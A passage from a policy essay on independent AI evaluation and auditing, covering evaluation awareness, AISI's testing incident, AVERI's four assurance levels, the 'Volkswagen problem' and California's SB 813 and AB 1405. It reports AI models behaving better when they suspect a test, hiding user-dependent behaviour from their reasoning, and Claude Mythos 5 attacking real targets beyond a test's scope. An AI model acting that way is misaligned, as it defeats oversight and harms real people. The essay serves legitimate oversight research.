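| 300,000 | Below about 0.001% | 10 |

Three thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the evaluator can only say that the rate is below about 1.6 in a thousand, and would need more than 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the original claim.

An evaluator can run 3,000 short questions cheaply, but long tasks take much more money and time. If each trial took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 3,000 trials would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years to run one after another. To finish in two weeks, an evaluator would have to run almost 140 at a time. A large developer could easily afford this, but a nonprofit with ten business days of access might not manage it. Outside evaluators are therefore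 likely to have tens or hundreds of trials, rather than thousands, for the behavior that matters most in AI agents, which work alone for hours.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Otherwise, 3,000 clean trials support a claim only about the model's behavior in tests.

### Models that suspect a test

That assumption is less reliable because recent models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

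In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it completes 3,000 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 96% of them, only the other 120 provide evidence about real use. The upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, then rises 25-fold, from 0.1% (3/3,000) to 2.5% (3/120).

The true effect is probably smaller. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. It may also have the same suspicion in ordinary use, so its test behavior could still be representative. An evaluator has to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior to decide how much to discount a clean result.

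In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, since a buyer cannot correct a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

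A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be using it. Krywko describes research from August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user, but newer ones do not. An evaluator who reads a newer model's reasoning could therefore miss the change in behavior.

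Outside testing can itself be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's cyber abilities with internet access, then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. AISI has since stopped connecting such tests to the internet by default.

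AISI then investigated why this happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation.

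This makes bad results more informative than clean ones. A model that behaves badly when it believes it is in a simulation may do the same in real use if it mistakes that for a simulation, while good behavior may only mean that the model recognized the test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. If the developer and the government's evaluator cannot settle this with far more information than the public has, a regulator should be cautious about relying on the improvement.

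### How much access an evaluator needs

Suspicion of tests has changed an older debate about how much access outside evaluators need. In early 2024, evaluators of leading models could usually do little more than send prompts and read the answers. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because an evaluator who sees only the final answer cannot study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter in front of it did.

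Casper and colleagues also argued that evaluators with access to a model's internals can find failures more efficiently and trace them to their causes more easily. To address developers' worry that deeper access will leak their secrets, they proposed letting evaluators analyze a model on the developer's servers without being able to copy it, having them work in secure facilities, or using legal safeguards like those in other industries. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from better access, though this doesn't weaken the arguments.

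*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended black-box testing later that year because it works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also argued that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That was a strong argument for testing the system instead of reading documents about it, but it holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

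Evaluators have better access now, though not always the kind that Casper and colleagues wanted. AISI can test models with their safeguards off, which lets it assess a model separately from its filters. METR can read models' reasoning and unredacted risk reports, and can question company staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, according to a progress report by METR (2026).

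Most of this is information about the model and the company rather than access to the model's internals. METR's summaries of its pre-release tests list API access, not access to the weights. Anthropic, by contrast, uses tools that examine a model's internal states to detect whether it is aware of being tested. An outsider would need the company's help to repeat that check. Better access would let outsiders check some of the developer's most important claims, although investigators in *AuditBench* often did worse with white-box tools.

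In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko reports that at Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable.

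Two critics doubt this would work as described. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that evaluators need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects the company to base its redactions on commercial and political interests.

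METR partly addresses the problem of redactions by judging whether the missing material matters, though readers still cannot see it. Its *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Capture is harder to prevent, because evaluators learn more about a company the longer they stay and probably also become more attached to it. Visits of a few weeks, like that of METR's researcher, reduce the attachment but leave less time to learn how the company works.

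## AVERI's proposal to audit whole companies at four levels of assurance

Evaluators who work inside an AI company see more than those who test its models from outside, but readers of their reports need to know how much confidence that access justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this, ranging from a few weeks' work on one system to permanent verification strict enough to support a treaty.

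The paper appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank. Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI and left in October 2024, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI wants all frontier developers to undergo outside audits. It does not intend to carry out most of them itself, though Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

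### Why the audit covers the company

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it. An internal version with wide permissions could delete critical files, a thief could copy the weights, and managers could overrule employees who want more testing. An auditor who examines only the finished product would miss these risks.

Theft is a realistic worry, since Brundage and colleagues cite at least two frontier developers that have already lost intellectual property related to AI research. They illustrate the danger of bad internal decisions with Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had certified 96% of the plane's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. Confidential interviews might have revealed that pressure, which tests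 of individual parts could not have done.

The proposed audit covers a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. A large block of unexplained computing time in the hardware records could mean that the company has trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or has lost track of its own activities. Governance includes who approves a release, how the company responds to incidents, and what incentives the people who wrote its safety documents had. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else the company provides.

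The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It would not cover slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The case for auditing the whole company is convincing, but the method is still incomplete. Auditors have no standard way to combine a test score, a security review and 20 interviews into one judgment about a company's risk. The audit would also cover safety culture, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of it at a frontier developer.

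### The four levels

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The cost estimates below are rough, and the dates for the higher levels assume substantial investment.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
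| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit examines one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, switch safety filters on and off, and see a limited amount of internal information. This access is enough to run private tests for dangerous abilities and to spot glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. The auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust, including those about how it trained the model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In some other professions,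 this work would not be thorough enough to be called an audit.

An AAL-2 audit covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and details of past incidents. The auditor also reads the company's full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor can then repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether managers followed the release rules, which should expose sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. But the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure for a particular model.

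At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system, process or decision, with white-box access to every model. They stay for years, monitor systems automatically and review major decisions as managers make them. An oversight body receives the full report, and someone other than the company must pay. The auditors could then conclude that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, and an elaborate conspiracy that tampered with the monitoring could deceive them.

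AAL-4 is for cases where auditors expect the company to cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect sites with little or no notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Computer chips would produce signed evidence of what they were running, and inspectors would destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering. The auditors would still have to take some things on trust, mainly that well-studied cryptography is sound and that nobody has found a completely new way to cheat. They could certify, for example, that a developer had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities.

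### Which level for which developer

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group could include any company that, in the past year, has produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

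AAL-1 is a practical minimum because audits at that level already exist, and the paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first. The leading developers need closer scrutiny because they are likely to create dangerous abilities first, when those abilities are least understood. A stricter requirement would have been premature in January, when AAL-3 looked at least very difficult and AAL-4 looked infeasible. Demanding more than auditors can deliver would also encourage them to cut corners.

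The right level also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an AAL-2 audit costs $500,000 more than an AAL-1 audit. If it lowers the chance of a $500 million loss by 0.1 percentage points, the expected savings equal the extra cost. For a $5 billion loss, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Much of that loss could fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses would choose too low a level.

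Neither recommended level is designed to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditor. The French implant maker PIP hid its orders of industrial silicone during audits, and a developer could similarly hide a model from an AAL-2 auditor. AAL-2 should still improve on current practice, because carelessness is probably more common than fraud.

The proposal may also change who pays auditors too late. It requires an outside source of money only at AAL-3, although Brundage and colleagues call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 and cite the Gujarat trial. They suggest an industry levy, a regulator-run fund, or payment by insurers, but do not choose among them. Independent payment could matter even more at the lower levels, because a lenient auditor can more easily overlook a problem when nobody expects a thorough search.

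### Testing a claim about stolen weights

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are protected against theft by organized criminals. The developer and the auditor would first have to agree on how much skill, money and inside help to assume the criminals have. Each level of assurance would then add to the auditor's checks.

| Level | What the auditor could do | What could still be wrong |
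|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the security policy and interview the people responsible | Staff may not follow the policy |
| AAL-2 | Attack a sample of the places that hold weights, and review access logs and past incidents | A place outside the sample may be weak |
| AAL-3 | Check every known copy, monitor access continuously and review exceptions to the rules | Someone may have tampered with the monitoring, or widely used software may have an unknown flaw |
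| AAL-4 | Add surprise inspections, signed evidence from hardware and rewards for insiders who report theft | Thieves may have a completely new method |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters a great deal for this claim. If the company keeps weights in 40 places and the auditor tests ten at random, the auditor has a 75% chance of missing a single weak place. Even if four places are weak, the auditor has a 30% chance of missing them all. A thief needs to find only one, and an employee could carry the weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

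Simulated attacks are also limited because better attackers might succeed where the hired testers fail. If the testers break in easily, though, real criminals with similar skills probably could too. The claim about organized criminals is still easier to check than the same claim about a foreign government, whose resources are much harder to imitate.

### The Volkswagen problem

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. According to eWeek, the software used enough of the exhaust-cleaning fluid only during a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of preventing this kind of deception in AI safety evaluations in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*.

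An AI developer could cheat by identifying the auditor's account and sending the auditor's requests to a safer model or through stricter filters. Even if the developer is honest, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to trust the company's claim that the tested system is the one customers use. An AAL-2 auditor would check this by comparing statistical patterns in the two systems' outputs. This might reveal a swapped model, but Brundage and colleagues say there has been little research on whether it would reveal a changed filter or a change to the hidden instructions a model receives.

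A fingerprint would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars on the test bench had the same software as the cars on the road. The software behaved differently in the two settings. California's air regulator found that the dosing of the fluid became insufficient and eventually stopped. The closest AI equivalent to the regulator's testing is the continuous monitoring at AAL-3, which would record what a system does for its users over months or years. AAL-4 adds protection against a company that tampers with the monitoring.

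Auditors at any level could also use the cheaper method of signing up as ordinary customers and comparing the results with those from their official access. Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment of auditors undermines tests of a company's platform-wide safeguards. Researchers who test these safeguards without permission may break the company's terms of use, so the paper recommends legal protection for those who act in good faith.

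The scandal also shows a risk in auditing whole companies. In early September 2015, shortly before the fraud became public, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index named Volkswagen the world's most sustainable car company. Fry (2015) reports in *VW fooled everyone. Was it the only one?* that the company scored 91 out of 100 on a long survey of corporate behavior. An auditor who examines the organization as well as the product therefore also has to check the company's answers against direct evidence. Under the proposal, direct evidence is the main basis for conclusions only at AAL-2 and above.

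### AVERI's money

The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". Its donors also include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. Brundage writes that no donor provides most of the money and that the donors from frontier companies are former staff or employees below executive level.

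AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but does accept API credits, which pay for the use of AI models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits. FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, accepts money from commercial developers but limits it to 10% of its annual revenue, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*.

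The ban on cash removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Credits create a smaller one, because an institute that needs them to run large tests would struggle without them. Some supporters also have an interest in the growth of auditing. Fathom campaigns for independent verification, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for insuring AI risks. People from both organizations helped write the paper, as did people from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Their experience is useful, but their argument that audits are worth the cost deserves some caution.

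### Secrecy and the risks of deep access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as training methods that competitors want to copy and details that would help people misuse a model. But Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on its laptops. The board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed to be fair.

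The paper also suggests dividing the most sensitive information among several auditors. This protects secrets but makes it harder to assess the company as a whole. A lead auditor can combine the findings, but must either learn many of the secrets or rely on colleagues' summaries.

Deep access creates a security risk because criminals could bribe or hack the auditors, including those checking whether the weights could be stolen. Secure test environments like those Casper and colleagues proposed would reduce this risk. They can also hide the auditors' questions from the company, which makes it harder for the company to cheat.

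Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Another approach, zero-knowledge proofs, uses cryptography to let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but these proofs still need too much computing power for large-scale use. Until such methods improve, high levels of assurance depend mostly on background checks, contracts and physical security. The objection is therefore much stronger against AAL-3, which opens every model to inspection, than against AAL-1.

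### Cost, speed and staff

A recent investigation suggests that the cost estimates may be too low. METR examined the Hugging Face incident, a hack in which a swarm of AI agents left about 1,300 transcripts and an unsanctioned message board containing some 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on the analysis, more than the lowest estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. Investigating an incident is a different task from auditing a company, but an AAL-2 auditor also has to review past incidents.

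A leading developer can easily afford such sums, but a start-up may not be able to. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some small companies might abandon a product rather than pay for even a basic audit. They expect automation to reduce costs, though auditors may spend the savings on deeper checks as the risks grow.

Keeping audits current is a harder problem, because an audit can be out of date within days of a change to the system. AVERI proposes checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine major training runs and releases when they happen, and monitor live systems automatically. They would specify the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model version and safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse after an important change. This is sensible, but there is no agreement yet on how large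 a change must be to count as important.

Auditors will also need AI to keep up with the volume of evidence. Many of the transcripts that METR examined ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged one million tokens each, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them. METR therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which its report described as often unreliable. It also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An auditor in this position depends on the company for the speed of its investigation as well as its evidence.

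The shortage of auditors may be the most immediate obstacle to AAL-2. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Under the proposal, lead auditors could hold no direct stake in their client, and other team members would have to disclose any they hold. Brundage and colleagues also propose recruiting academic researchers and having large accounting and consulting firms work with AI specialists. They expect these measures to supply enough auditors for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not enough to audit every frontier developer at the highest.

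Independence rules make the shortage worse. Other professions often consider an audit firm's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist firm would have to find other kinds of client or work under a looser limit.

### Trials since January

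The most relevant experience since the paper came out is from METR, which studied AI agents inside four developers, tested Anthropic's monitoring from within, and read the raw reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. These projects used some of the access and methods of AAL-2, but each focused on a particular risk or incident rather than a company's safety and security as a whole.

AVERI also helped write AEF-1, a first standard for evaluators that covers areas such as access, independence and conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one for full audits. The paper proposes an official body that would inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation if they do poor work. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen US company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

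Developers can still decide whether to take part. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, and wants audits that can change how companies behave (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

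Brundage and colleagues agree that market pressure may not be enough, partly because some developers sell little or nothing to businesses. They recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health care and defense. They do not settle whether the law should require audits of every frontier developer, or which safety standards those audits should apply. Most existing laws require a developer to have a safety policy but say little about what it must contain, so even an AAL-4 audit might show only that a company had followed a weak policy.

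## California's independent verification organizations

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that take a first step toward the official oversight that AVERI wants for auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert AI assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires anyone to be audited.

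SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious idea called regulatory markets. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current. But if they leave the details to industry standards bodies, private companies end up deciding questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear in return for more efficient services. The proposed solution divides the work:

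- Government sets the outcomes. An outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars.
- Private regulators, which need a government license, work out how to achieve those outcomes. A regulator of banks might build software that continually samples their transactions and tests their AI systems.
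- Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
- Government audits the private regulators to see whether they are achieving the outcomes.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier statement of the theory, companies compare regulators on cost and efficiency, so a regulator that finds a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety should win clients. This works best where government can measure the outcome quickly. A bank's fraud rate may reveal a careless regulator within months, but when catastrophes are rare, a careless regulator and a strict one could both go years without one. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose a regulator.

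### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. A month later, its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, turned it into a Fathom-sponsored plan for private AI certifiers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), part of a database of California legislation, collects the bill's versions and the legislature's analyses.

| Version | Who approves the verifiers | What they check against | Effect in an injury suit |
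|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | The certifier's own plan | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The certifier's plan, subject to state minimum requirements | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | The IVO's own plan | None |
| June and July 2026 | An agency, using a commission's criteria | Minimum and advanced state standards | Audit relevant but not conclusive (added in July) |
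| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Methods the IVO proposes in its application | Audit relevant but not conclusive |

Under the bill's 2025 versions, the attorney general could have accepted or rejected a certifier's plan but not changed it. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence. The May version partly addressed this by adding state rules on conflicts of interest, but the bill stalled later that month in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

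The version of the bill that returned in January 2026 dropped the legal protection for certified developers and replaced the attorney general with a specialist commission. Its members could not own shares in individual AI companies, or take a job with an IVO for a year after leaving. But each IVO would still have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, which reverses the division of labor in the theory. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records the trade association TechNet's complaint that the new framework "lacks clear incentives". TechNet opposed the bill, but the complaint was fair. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, lists market advantage, legal protection and insurance coverage as possible reasons for developers to take part, and SB 813 no longer offered legal protection.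 Panelists at the workshop also thought industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak.

The June text came closest to the theory because the state would have set the targets. A minimum standard would have shown whether a system met California law, and an advanced standard whether it substantially exceeded the law. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard. This would have given buyers something definite to compare, but legislative analysts expected the work to cost the state money every year. They did not know the exact amount but thought it would probably be tens of millions of dollars.

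In late August lawmakers dropped the commission and both sets of standards. The amended bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0. Nine organizations were on record against the bill in January, but the analysis for the final vote lists only one, the Business Software Alliance. The changes saved the state money and made the bill easier to pass, but they removed government's main role under the theory, which is to set how safe an AI system has to be. SB 813 now covers only how an agency chooses verifiers.

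### The legal shield from both sides

An example in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 text shows how much the legal protection changed. A developer gets an AI application certified and sells it to a company that runs self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian.

Under the March text, the family could not have won damages from either company unless it proved intentional misconduct. The company running the cars would also have had a reason not to investigate problems, because what it learned might later show intent. The May text protected only the developer, and the family could have overcome the presumption with evidence that the developer had been careless. Under the signed law, the family can sue both companies in the ordinary way, and an audit is one piece of evidence among others.

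The May presumption would probably have mattered most when a lawyer was deciding whether to take a case, since the injured person in an ordinary negligence suit already has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Most of the evidence about how a developer tested its model is in the developer's own files, and a state-approved certificate would have made a long search through them seem less likely to be worthwhile.

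The main argument for a shield is that developers need a reason to volunteer for scrutiny. According to the 2025 bill's findings, lower litigation risk encourages investment and rewards companies for taking more care than the law demands. The main objection is that injured people fund this reward by receiving less compensation. Suppose a developer's negligence causes $10 million of harm a year, and it compensates everyone in full. Certification costs $1 million and prevents a fifth of the harm, but the shield reduces compensation for the remaining $8 million by 30%, leaving injured people $2.4 million short.

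| | No certification | Certification with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | $10 million | $8 million |
| Compensation paid | $10 million | $5.6 million |
| Harm without compensation | $0 | $2.4 million |
| Cost of certification | $0 | $1 million |
| Total cost to the developer | $10 million | $6.6 million |

Harm and certification together now cost $9 million instead of $10 million, so society as a whole is better off. The developer saves $3.4 million, but injured people bear $2.4 million in losses that they did not bear before. If certification prevented only 5% of the harm, the combined cost would rise to $10.5 million, yet the developer would still save $2.35 million. Many developers could therefore apply for a shield even when certification costs more than the harm it prevents.

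These figures don't account for changes in the developer's own behavior. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warns that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks beyond what the certifier required. But the example may overstate what victims would lose, since they often fail to get full compensation even without a shield.

A presumption of reasonable care makes sense only if certified developers are careful, which depends on how often the certifier misses careless ones. Under the May text, a certificate from a nearly useless certifier would have had the same legal force as one from a good certifier. The attorney general could have revoked a bad certifier's designation, but probably only after someone had been hurt.

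The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people in suits over harm from AI, argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed sound safety standards. The signed law similarly makes an audit relevant to such a suit but not conclusive, so it does little to protect developers or weaken injured people's claims.

The new wording might even put pressure on developers that skip an audit. Failure to follow a standard cannot create liability on its own, but a lawyer could argue that a careful company would have used an assessor the state considers competent. Courts may not accept that argument, but the Business Software Alliance fears that voluntary audits will become expected in practice. That would give developers an incentive to be audited without weakening injured people's legal claims.

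### What the signed law does

SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and the bill's text does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements", but these apply to auditors, not to the companies that build AI.

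By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and develop procedures for suspending these organizations. The law sets no date for designating the first one. An applicant must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It must also tell the agency which tests and methods it proposes to use.

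The rule on fees changed two days after the commission disappeared. The August 24 text barred an IVO from depending financially in any way on the company it was assessing. The August 26 text, which became law, lets an IVO charge that company reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

The earlier ban offered more protection but might have left nobody to pay for the work, because the bill provided no public money or industry levy. The final rule makes the work financially possible, but a developer can still reward a lenient verifier by hiring it again. Anthropic supported SB 813, but its own proposal for federal rules would go further on this point. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

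Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarizing its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why. The January text would also have required the report to include the combined results of the IVO's assessments, any remedies it prescribed, and whether the developers complied. The signed law dropped this requirement, so outsiders cannot tell whether an IVO passes half its clients or all of them. It also dropped a clause that let the state revoke an IVO's designation if a system the IVO had verified caused a serious harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to check for.

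### The registry of auditors

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors than SB 813. A "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. An IVO has an additional designation for expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems themselves. Anthropic drew this distinction in its letter of support, which described the IVO's job as checking a developer's homework.

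According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open the auditor registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, auditors must register before they offer or conduct a covered audit. They will pay an annual fee and show their registration number in advertisements, and anyone will be able to report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

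A registered auditor may not take an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. It may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, or retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the signed law mentions neither waiting period. Dropping them would weaken the law unless the general rule on conflicts covers auditors who hope to work for a client later, since they have much the same reason to please the client as auditors already negotiating for a job.

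Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these duties because they answer to the California Board of Accountancy. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the board investigates. The exemption avoids two sets of rules for one profession, but the board will have to judge work on AI systems, which few of its members are likely to know well.

The cost of running the registry could also affect who joins it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If 100 auditors had to split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that fee, but a small nonprofit might stay out of the market.

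### What supporters and opponents argued

In 2025, California lawmakers removed audit requirements from bills on frontier models and companion chatbots before passing them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the removals mainly to the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards apply, and how to hold auditors accountable. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups had made the same point in a letter opposing AB 1405, calling the existing network of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

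Supporters said SB 813 would provide the missing framework. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, whereas a standing commission could revise them. Fathom said that experts would set the criteria and that verified companies would gain an advantage over competitors. According to the Senate analysis of April 2025, Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself, which gave it a stake in the result. It is a nonprofit and accepts no corporate donations, but it could still gain influence from the role.

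The trade groups did not want California to build the framework. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to oversee standards for fields as different as health care, transport and banking, while established standards bodies can draw on thousands of experts. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face conflicting definitions of best practice.

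The Chamber made a good point about expertise, and the final law avoids the problem by leaving methods to the IVOs. The law also requires the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept equivalent reports prepared for other purposes, which should reduce duplication. The argument for waiting is weaker because agreement can take years, as Europe's late standards show, and a state that waits for international consensus may have no qualified auditors when it needs them.

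The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill to the end, partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs would be competent and credible. This is a reasonable criticism of the final text, which leaves nearly all the details to the agency. But the June version contained more detail, and trade groups opposed that too.

### When leniency pays

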